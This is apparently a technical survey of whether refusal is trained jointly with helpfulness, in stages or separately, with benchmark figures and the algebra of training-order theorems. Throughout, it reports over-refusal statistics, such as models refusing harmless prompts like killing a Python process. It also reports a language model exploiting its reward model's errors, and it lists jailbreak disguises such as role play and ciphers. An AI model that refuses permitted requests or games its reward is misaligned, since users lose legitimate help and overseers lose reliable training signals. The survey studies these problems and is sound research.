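# Refusal Trained Separately From Helpfulness or Together With It: Effects on Robustness, Over-Refusal and Generalization

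## Refusal, helpfulness and the ways to separate them

Developers train language models to be helpful, which means doing what the user asks accurately and fully, and harmless, which means avoiding harmful output. These objectives can conflict. Refusal means declining all or part of a request because fulfilling it could cause harm. It is the simplest way to be harmless, though a safe partial answer can also work. A developer can teach both objectives in one training run, teach one after the other, or teach them to different models and combine the results. The choice may affect how well refusal withstands attacks and later training, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and how well refusal generalizes to requests, languages and settings that the training did not cover.

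Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, and a harmless request that resembles a harmful one is a borderline prompt. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, with one about how to kill a person, which a model should refuse to answer. Early chat models often refused the harmless question too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a reply that declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Training that only weakened the model's reaction to "kill" would improve its response to the harmless question but worsen its response to the harmful one.

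Lambert traces such failures partly to the developer's guidelines for choosing training data and to deployment settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation). Any claim that separating the objectives caused more or less refusal has to rule out these other causes.

### How a model learns to help and to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a collection of trillions of fragments. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no habit of answering questions or declining them. Supervised fine-tuning builds that habit. The developer collects requests with written responses, and training raises the probability of each response. The model learns refusals at this stage in the same way as other responses, by imitating written examples.

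Written examples show the model what to do but do not rank one acceptable answer above another, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a person chooses between two responses to the same request. A reward model, also called a preference model, learns from these choices to give each response y to a request x a score r(x, y). Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that a person would pick each response, and a 2-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 88% that a person would pick the higher-scoring one.

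Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses with high scores. Developers subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, an earlier version of the same model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then maximizes the average of

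r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

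The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates human judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against only one. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models' scores showed similar improvement. Beyond that, the reward model used in training scored the language model higher than the other did, a sign that the language model was exploiting that reward model's errors. Similarly, if a reward model overrates polite refusals, a language model trained against it could learn to refuse far too often, and a weak penalty would do little to prevent this.

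Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. It treats β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the score of a response and applies the pairwise formula above to the language model itself. Training raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, and lowers that of the rejected one. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, describe this as turning alignment into a classification problem. Basic DPO has no reward model to split in two, so developers who use it have to separate the objectives somewhere else.

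### Where the objectives can separate

There are five such places.

| Point | Together | Apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | One reward model scores every response | One reward model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness |
| Training examples | Ordinary and harmful requests share a dataset | Each objective has its own dataset |
| Order of stages | One run covers both objectives | One objective comes first and the other afterwards |
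| Model weights | One model learns both | Each objective trains its own copy, and the developer combines the copies |
| Time of introduction | Refusal enters during pretraining, beside general text | Refusal enters only after pretraining |

Joint training trains one model for helpfulness and harmlessness in the same run. Staged training trains one model for one objective and then the other. Separate training gives each objective its own reward model or its own copy of the language model and combines the results later. These terms describe individual steps, so a pipeline can be separate at one step and joint at the next.

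Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately but trained on them jointly. Crowdworkers on the helpfulness task asked for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the better of two responses at each turn, so their conversations tended to improve. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more* harmful response, so their conversations tended to get worse. The team found that a preference model trained mainly for either aim did worse than chance on the other, so they trained one on the mixture and used its scores as the reward for training a single assistant.

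Conversely, a developer can train two reward models, compute a combined score such as helpfulness + λ × harmlessness, and train one language model on the result. λ sets how much harmlessness counts relative to helpfulness, and the developer can change it without collecting new comparisons. But the language model still receives a single score for each response, as it would from one reward model. Nothing keeps the objectives separate inside the language model, so any benefit of using two reward models must come from better scores or from control over λ.

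Separating the weights goes further, and may produce a merged model or two models that the developer uses for different purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version without safeguards, and external testers who receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. The helpful-only version lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. Methods also differ in when they introduce refusal. Most refusal training happens after pretraining, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is an attempt to begin alignment with the first token, the first fragment of text that the model learns from.

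### Measuring robustness

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that a model fulfils, and it depends heavily on the disguise. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which they presented in seven ways, including a plain request, role play, a simple letter cipher and text without vowels. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fulfilled 6.7% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 45.3% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so either figure alone would misrepresent its safety.

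The absence of a refusal is also a poor test of whether a model fulfilled a harmful request. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic classifier counted replies from Anthropic's models as engagement when they steered people toward support services, although those replies gave no harmful help. Checking only for a refusal can also miss replies that decline part of a request but help with the rest. Anthropic describes a reply in which Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose, then gave specific details about making the injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged answers of this kind for procedural detail. A judge of attack success therefore needs to check whether the content of a reply helps with the harm.

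Robustness also includes whether refusal survives later training. One example is benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, such as math problems, with no intent to change safety. To test whether refusal survives, a researcher measures the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompts and judge, and calculates the increase. Two models that both start at 5% can end with very different rates, which is one reason it matters how refusal was trained. The researcher also needs to measure over-refusal before and after, because fine-tuning may change the model's willingness to answer requests in general.

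### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts in ten categories, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent acts in video games and questions about history. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. Röttger and colleagues read every response by hand and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a reply that objects to killing time at the airport and then suggests ways to do it. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that system prompt, and with no change to the weights, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%.

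Current models get nearly the best possible scores on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models on it and found refusal rates between 0.4% and 2.8%. XSTest can still identify a badly trained research model, but the differences among good models are too small to rank training methods.

OR-Bench is larger and harder. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the 80,000 borderline prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe. From these they picked a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and they added 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse. Jordan's six models refused 6.2% to 32.8% of the hard set and 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts. Both sets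 still distinguish between models, but they are less reliably labeled than XSTest. OR-Bench's automatic filter lets some harmful prompts through, and selecting prompts that several models refused probably concentrates those mistakes in the hard set, so some refusals there may be correct.

Over-refusal figures from different papers are seldom comparable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports the average of two rates, one on 962 OR-Bench prompts and one on 214 XSTest prompts, so its figure is not comparable with either benchmark's own score. Many researchers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, and Jordan found that this can overcount or undercount them. Across all the prompts, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which declines more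 conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judge models.

A refusal may come from a filter outside the model. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to Opus 5. A classifier that the provider runs outside the model blocked 794 of them, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Retraining the model would not change what the classifier blocks. Experiments on training need access to the model without such filters, or at least a separate count of the prompts the filters block.

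### Measuring generalization

Refusal generalizes if the model refuses harmful requests in situations its training data didn't directly cover, such as a new type of harm, a new language, a long conversation or a task that involves operating tools. Anthropic tests harmful and harmless requests across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages, and separately tests whether the model will misuse coding tools or a computer when a user asks. Testing both kinds of request in every language is good practice, because a model that refused everything in Hindi would seem to have generalized perfectly if it were tested only on harmful requests.

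A model that refuses well in seven languages may have seen refusals in all seven during training, so broad coverage does not prove transfer. To show transfer, a researcher has to leave a language or a category of harm out of the training data and then test on it. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model whose training data they do not know.

### Why the outcomes belong together

Suppose that four models each receive 100 disguised harmful requests and 100 borderline prompts. The counts are invented.

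| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Borderline prompts refused | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 points |
| B, answers everything | 100 | 0 | 0 points |
| C | 10 | 15 | 75 points |
| D | 4 | 45 | 51 points |

Judged only by attack success, A is perfect and D beats C. But A refuses every prompt, and Röttger and colleagues note that such a model is useless. Judged only by over-refusal, B is best. The last column subtracts the refusal rate on borderline prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones, a measure statisticians call Youden's J. A and B both score zero because each treats harmful and borderline prompts the same way. The measure counts one harmful answer as exactly as bad as one needless refusal, so a developer worried about biological weapons may reasonably prefer D.

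Real models show the same gap between refusing often and refusing well. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design that varied the danger of the target protein but kept the task the same. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 distinguished the levels of danger best, with a J of 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

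A training method can also appear to improve safety when it has only made the model more cautious. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the ranking by refusal of toxic prompts and the ranking by refusal of harmless ones correlated at 0.89, so most of the safer models also over-refused more. Even a system prompt can move a model along this trade-off. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of Anthropic's harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. Evidence that separate or joint training is better therefore has to show an improvement in one rate without a comparable loss in the other.

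### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparisons of training methods should use the same starting model, because models learn different things during pretraining, and a method applied to a base model that already declines some requests has less refusal left to teach. The training examples should also match, including the proportion of harmful to harmless requests, since a dataset with more refusals can produce more refusal under any method.

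The comparison should also match the number of updates, the small adjustments that training makes to the weights, which is easy to overlook. Training two copies of a model for 1,000 updates each and merging them takes 2,000 updates, so a joint run of 1,000 is a weak baseline. In staged training, the second objective always has the final influence on the weights, so the experimenter should run both orders. The reference model and the strength of the penalty for moving away from it should also be the same. A staged pipeline often resets the reference to the model from the end of the first stage, which allows the model to move further in total. Equal penalty strengths (β) do not guarantee equal movement either. Lambert notes that training methods differ in how much KL distance they use, so the distance itself is worth measuring.

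Few studies meet all of these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues come closer than most, though they vary the training objective, not whether helpfulness and refusal are trained separately. They started from the same three base models each time and matched the training settings. They used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and in a second version they added written reasoning before each safety decision. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the added reasoning cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 31.0% to 7.9% and over-refusal on XSTest from 36.0% to 0.8%. Because the prompts were the same, this is strong evidence that the reasoning helped, at least on that model and with over-refusal counted by phrase matching.

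Their third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so they trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts. It brought attack success down to 0.0% and left over-refusal at 31.6%. ORPO also uses no reference model, so it has no penalty to match. Because the method and the data changed together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

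## Why training order should not matter in theory, and where the theory fails

In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved that under idealized conditions, training for helpfulness first, safety first, or both together produces the same model, even though one might expect a model to refuse more if safety training came last. Their method, stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization (SACPO), trains in stages, usually with DPO. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but real training departs from most of its assumptions.

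### The best model under a penalty

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If training could choose any probabilities at all for the responses to a prompt, the best choice would be

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales. A smaller β makes the factors more extreme.

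To see why this choice is best, rewrite the objective in terms of π_r. For any model π it equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term is the same for every π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective peaks only when π equals π_r. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same identity to measure how far a model falls short of the optimum. The model's objective is below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

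Now train π_r again, this time on a safety score g(x, y), with π_r as the new reference model and a penalty of strength β/λ. The same formula applies, and the new factor is exp(λg/β). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the result is proportional to

π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(λg/β) = π_ref · exp((r + λg)/β).

The right-hand side also describes the best model for the combined reward r + λg in a single run with penalty β. Training for safety first gives the same result, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. In either order, the penalty must be β for helpfulness and β/λ for safety.

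### The safety constraint and λ

Wachi and colleagues start from a constraint rather than a weighted sum. They look for the model that maximizes helpfulness reward minus the penalty, among models whose average safety score is at least some threshold b. Safe RLHF, which trains two reward models, addresses the same kind of problem in one run. The constraint determines the multiplier λ, which is the weight on safety in the combined reward. If the most helpful model already meets the threshold, the correct λ is zero. Otherwise, it is the value at which the average safety score equals b.

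The proof assumes the Slater condition, which requires at least one model to meet the safety threshold by some margin. A model that refuses anything risky would usually qualify. The condition guarantees that a correct, finite λ exists. This λ is at most the reward lost by switching from the best model to the cautious one, divided by the cautious model's safety margin.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request by complying, refusing, or giving safe help, such as support for the person asking. In this invented example, these responses start with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Helpfulness training multiplies the weights by 4, 1 and 2, and safety training multiplies them by 1/16, 1 and 1.

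| Stage | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Safe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| **Helpfulness first** | | | |
| After helpfulness | 74.1% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| After safety | 15.2% | 36.4% | 48.5% |
| **Safety first** | | | |
| After safety | 5.9% | 56.5% | 37.6% |
| After helpfulness | 15.2% | 36.4% | 48.5% |

When helpfulness training comes first, it changes the weights to 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum, 2.7, gives the second row. Safety training then cuts the 2.0 to 0.125 and leaves the others unchanged. When safety training comes first, it cuts the 0.5 to 0.03125, and helpfulness training then raises that to the same 0.125. Halfway through, harmful compliance is 74% in the helpfulness-first model and 6% in the safety-first model, but both models end with the same weights.

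The final 15% depends on the chosen λ. To get harmful compliance to at most 5%, the developer would have to raise λ until the safety factor was about 1/54. Refusal and safe help would keep their ratio of 3 to 4, because they have the same safety score and differ only in their helpfulness score.

### Why the penalty has to be reverse KL

The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the responses of the model being trained. A forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses. Wachi and colleagues note that their theorem holds only for reverse KL, because the proof relies on turning a sum of scores into a product of factors.

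With a forward penalty, the best model has probabilities β · π_ref/(μ − r), where μ makes them sum to 1. Applying this formula twice, once for each score, does not give the same model as applying it once to the sum of the scores, so the order matters even when every stage is optimized perfectly. With the scores from the worked example and β = λ = 1, harmful compliance is 22.7% when helpfulness is trained first, 39.3% when safety is trained first, and 20.3% when they are trained together.

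### When a stage stops short of its optimum

Training cannot freely set a real network's output probabilities. *PoEM* (2026) derives the same product of factors for any weighted sum of rewards, but notes that limited model capacity and imperfect optimization can keep a trained model from reaching the optimum.

Unequal progress between stages is enough to make the order matter. Suppose that in the worked example the first stage reaches its optimum but the second covers only half the distance in log-probabilities, so that its factors are replaced by their square roots. With helpfulness first, the safety factor for harmful compliance is 1/4 instead of 1/16, and the model ends with 41.7% harmful compliance and 25.0% refusal. With safety first, helpfulness is the unfinished stage, and the model ends with 9.7% harmful compliance and 46.5% refusal. Here the first objective has more influence, although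 the last one is usually expected to.

A small KL penalty weight β makes it harder to notice when a training stage has missed its optimum. The shortfall in the objective is β times the KL divergence from the optimum, so a model trained with β = 0.01 can have ten times the divergence of one trained with β = 0.1 and show the same shortfall. The next stage then uses that model as its reference, so the error carries over.

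Order also matters at the level of single updates. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) compares one joint update with two half-sized updates in sequence, and finds that the sequence adds a term that depends on the order. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, and one objective has its optimum at +1 and the other at −1. Joint updates settle at 0. Alternating updates that each close a tenth of the remaining distance settle at about −0.05 if the objective with its optimum at −1 always goes second. This bias is small because the objectives alternate. Training to completion on the first objective and then the second, with no penalty, would end at −1.

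### When λ is wrong

An incorrect λ gives the same wrong result in either order. In the worked example, halving λ changes the safety factor to 1/4, and both orders end at 41.7% harmful compliance. Doubling λ leaves harmful compliance at 1.1% and refusal at 42.4%.

Wachi and colleagues trained with several values of λ and compared the results, rather than searching for the correct value during training, because evaluations of a language model are noisy and each new value requires more optimization. They also averaged model weights to get intermediate trade-offs. Developers who fix the first stage and tune only the second may settle on different values of λ for the two training orders, and their final models would then differ without contradicting the theorem.

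The paper also bounds how much errors in the two scores and in λ can reduce helpfulness and safety, assuming that both scores are linear functions of known features. The bounds contain the exponential of twice the combined error divided by β. This exponential is about 2.7 when the combined error is half of β, and about 22,000 when β is ten times smaller and the error is unchanged. Actual losses may be far smaller than these upper limits, but a weak penalty leaves little guaranteed protection against bad scores.

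### When the reference model does not advance

Training order is irrelevant in theory only if the second stage uses the model from the end of the first stage as its reference. If the second stage starts from that model but still penalizes distance from the original one, then a second stage that is optimized exactly gives the same result as if the first stage had never happened. In the example, training on safety last gives 5.9% harmful compliance and 56.5% refusal, while training on helpfulness last gives 74.1% harmful compliance and 11.1% refusal.

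Many pipelines have a second stage, such as supervised fine-tuning, whose loss has no penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Behavior learned in the first stage then survives only because the second stage was short, the weights moved little, or the new data happened to agree with the old.

### When the safety data omit harmless prompts

The theorem assumes r and g are known for every prompt, but a dataset gives information only about the prompts it contains. If all the safety comparisons come from harmful requests, g could take any value on harmless ones and fit the data equally well. The trained network's behavior on harmless requests then depends on how it extrapolates from the harmful ones.

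A model asked how to kill a Python process might start with an 80% chance of answering and a 20% chance of refusing. If helpfulness training multiplies the weight of answering by 4, the refusal rate falls to 5.9%. Both responses are safe, so a correct safety score would leave that rate unchanged. But if the network has learned from harmful prompts to divide the weight of any direct answer to a question about killing by 16, the weight of answering becomes 0.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.2. This equals the weight of refusing, so the model refuses half the time.

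| How far the safety penalty on answering spreads | Factor on answering | Refusal rate on the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 5.9% |
| Partly | 1/4 | 20.0% |
| Completely | 1/16 | 50.0% |

Reversing the order does not help if the network extrapolates in the same way, because the same factors multiply to the same result. Joint training on the same data would not help either, because the data would still have the same gap. The over-refusal comes from missing data, so an experimenter who compared only the two orders would find no difference and miss the problem. The order could still matter indirectly if training on helpfulness first taught the network to distinguish the two senses of "kill", which changed how it extrapolated later.

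In principle, a KL penalty measured on harmless prompts would keep the model near its first-stage behavior on those prompts. However, DPO compares the model with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. For this reason, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the two stages use different kinds of data.

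Experiments with a version of Llama 3 fit the idea that staging is not always the main problem. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that sequential and simultaneous training both kept safety above 97.5% but severely reduced helpfulness. The sequentially trained models won only 34% to 46% of helpfulness comparisons, where the model before this training would score 50%. Merging the stages was not enough to prevent the loss of helpfulness, though these results do not isolate missing harmless prompts as the cause.

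### The order experiment

Wachi and colleagues tested the prediction on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a conversational model that answers both harmless and harmful requests. They trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains more than 30,000 expert evaluations. Experts ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. It judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts, written to provoke unsafe answers. The researchers used separate prompts because, in early trials on shared prompts, safety-trained models were rated more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

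For each order, the first penalty was fixed and the second took four values from 0.01 to 0.1. The theorem applies only when each objective has the same penalty in both orders, which is true of just one pair of runs. The last row of the table below has no matching run with helpfulness trained first.

| Training | Helpfulness penalty | Safety penalty | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
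|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1 | none | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only | none | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.01 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

(The paper's results label the fourth row's helpfulness penalty 0.05, duplicating another run, but its list of settings implies 0.1.)

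The matched runs differ by 4.5 points in helpfulness and 1.4 in harmlessness. With so few prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 4 points, so the experiment is consistent with the theorem but could not have detected a modest effect of order. The paper's error figures are smaller because they come from having GPT-4 judge the responses three times, and they exclude variation from retraining the models.

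The team identified the last row, where the second-stage penalty (β/λ in the paper) was 0.01, as an exception. They suggested limited model capacity or errors in DPO optimization as possible causes, but didn't settle on an explanation. The row conflicts with the theory because weakening the helpfulness penalty should raise the average helpfulness reward, yet the win rate fell below that of the model trained only for safety. The training order may not be the cause. A run with helpfulness first and both penalties at 0.01 would show whether it was. Without that run, overoptimization under a weak penalty is at least as plausible as an effect of order, and would resemble what Bai and colleagues saw when a language model exploited its reward model's errors.

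Changing the algorithm had a larger effect than changing the order. The theory also permits Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. When KTO replaced DPO in the safety stage, at a penalty of 0.01, harmlessness ended at 45.4%, below the 49.0% measured before any safety training. Using KTO for helpfulness and DPO for safety worked well, with harmlessness at 85.6%.

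The experiment leaves over-refusal largely untested because the 129 helpfulness prompts were ordinary harmless requests, with no set of borderline prompts such as XSTest. The experts had also ranked the same pairs for both objectives, so both stages drew on the same collection of prompts. The team repeated the method on Llama 2 and Pythia-6.9B, but only with helpfulness first.

### Later theory on staged and joint training

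*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any number of datasets and to a family of methods that includes DPO. The paper proves that training order does not matter if every stage reaches its exact optimum and the data determine the score difference between every pair of responses to every prompt. Safety data without harmless prompts violate the second condition.

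They also tested this in practice. They divided a preference dataset into nine sources, trained four small models on three, six or nine of them in three different orders, and measured how strongly each model favored the better response in 512 held-out pairs. Changing the order never shifted these preferences by more than twice the variation from changing the random seed. This is better evidence than a single pair of runs, but all nine sources rewarded generally good answers. Helpfulness and safety would be a harder test because they can conflict.

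The joint training in these theorems also adds two scores, whereas many developers pool two preference datasets in one DPO run, which averages the preferences. Tamine and colleagues point out that pooling can give a different result from staged training even when the optimization is exact.

Suppose that the data in the worked example compare only harmful compliance with refusal, in equal numbers for each objective, and that all penalties equal 1. The factor of 4 for compliance then means that helpfulness raters prefer it 80% of the time, and the factor of 1/16 means that safety raters prefer refusal 94% of the time. Staged training moves the ratio of compliance to refusal from 5:3 to 5:12. In the pooled data 57% of raters prefer refusal, which moves the ratio only to about 5:4, so the model still complies more often than it refuses. Tamine and colleagues compared the two procedures in only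 one model, where they gave different results on just 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs, but again the sources were not in conflict.

Fernando and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about staging. They prove that when supervised fine-tuning follows DPO, the final model can, for some datasets, stay a fixed amount worse than the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The two theorems are compatible because the supervised stage here has no penalty that holds the model near its first-stage behavior. They propose picking one of the two objectives at random for each update, which comes close to joint training with little extra computation. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on preference data by up to 31% over the sequential method. Their result applies directly to a pipeline that teaches refusal by DPO and then fine-tunes on ordinary answers, but much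 less to one that runs DPO twice and updates the reference model.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains how an unpenalized training stage erases earlier behavior. It describes a model as a mixture with weight w on an old behavior and 1 − w on a new one. If the two behaviors do not overlap, supervised training on new examples alone adds log(1/(1 − w)) to the loss. That term is smallest at w = 0, so training removes the old behavior even if the model had learned it perfectly. If 10% of the examples are old, the loss is lowest at w = 0.1. Reinforcement learning toward a target that includes the old behavior also preserves it. The analysis does not include prompts, so it cannot represent a model that keeps refusing harmful requests while it learns from harmless ones.

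*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raises the supervised loss, and that the reverse order lowers the reward. Such a decline in the first objective does not by itself show that staging failed. In the worked example, safety training also cuts the average helpfulness reward by about half, yet the result is still the best joint compromise. The final model should therefore be compared with a jointly trained model, not with the same model before its second stage.

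Reinforcement learning makes order matter in a way the algebra leaves out, because the model trains on its own responses. If the first stage has made a kind of response very rare, the second may never sample it and so cannot reinforce it, however highly it would score. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues on these grounds that changing the order of stages changes the result. In its experiments, two different first stages produced models with equal accuracy, but the same reinforcement learning then affected those models very differently. A test score taken between stages is therefore a poor predictor of how the next stage will go.

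The evidence on sequential DPO is mixed so far. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on successive preferences in four settings. Later training could erode the earlier preference, leave it stable or strengthen it, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong their signals were and which came first. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) examines the same question in models that use tools.

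## One reward model or two

The theory of training order assumes that the helpfulness and safety scores are given. In practice, developers train either one or two reward models on human comparisons to produce these scores. A single model takes less compute and needs no formula for combining scores, but it has to learn both when a refusal is the better response and when it is the worse one.

### Mixing both kinds of comparison

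In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, changing the mixture in steps of 10% from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. The worse-than-chance results came from the models trained on only one objective, which often learned the opposite of what the other required.

Between the extremes, larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. They were also less sensitive to the weight w in the training loss, L_helpfulness + w · L_harmlessness. Raising w from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A reward model that classified every request correctly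 would work like two reward models in one network, so training two would not improve accuracy.

### What small mixed reward models lose

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared the alternatives in more detail in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models: a helpfulness-only, a harmlessness-only and a mixed version of each of six base models, with three random seeds for each version. Three of the base models were from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three were from SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They trained the reward models on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released and tested them on three public benchmarks, in which a reward model must score the correct response above the wrong ones.

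| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest prompts that deserve an answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Offensive requests that deserve a refusal | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests that deserve a refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
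| Instructions with a misleading wrong answer (LLMBar Neighbor) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The harmlessness-only reward models scored the refusal higher than the answer 94% of the time on XSTest prompts that should be answered. A language model trained with only such a reward model would learn to refuse nearly every borderline prompt.

On each half of XSTest, the mixed reward models did worse than the better single-objective type, but they were much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored refusal higher on 86.1% of the harmful prompts and 36.1% of the harmless ones, a difference of 50 points. The difference was about 4 points for the harmlessness-only models and 3 for the helpfulness-only ones. A fair test would therefore compare a mixed reward model with both single-objective models, their scores combined. Tanwar and Atanasova did not test that combination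 or train a language model against any of the rewards.

Tanwar and Atanasova measured how much single-objective behavior the mixed models kept. They took the test items that at least one single-objective model got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This retention score averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. It was high for simple behavior, at 0.87 for refusing offensive requests and 0.96 for the hard version of AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following. It was lower for refusing dangerous requests (0.43), factual accuracy (0.40) and LLMBar Neighbor (0.24). They conclude that joint training preserves coarse behavior but degrades subtler skills.

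Some of the low figures have other possible explanations. The harmlessness-only models did well on LLMBar Neighbor, where the wrong answer looks helpful, but they also scored the worse answer higher on 82% of ordinary instructions. A general bias against helpful-looking answers would produce both results. If so, the mixed models scored lower on Neighbor because they lost this bias rather than a skill.

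The ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data may also matter. Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in their full dataset. Tanwar and Atanasova list a dataset of 161,000, which suggests that they used nearly all of it and trained their mixed models on almost three times as much helpfulness data as harmlessness data. More harmlessness data might have improved the 41.6% on dangerous requests, but perhaps also increased over-refusal.

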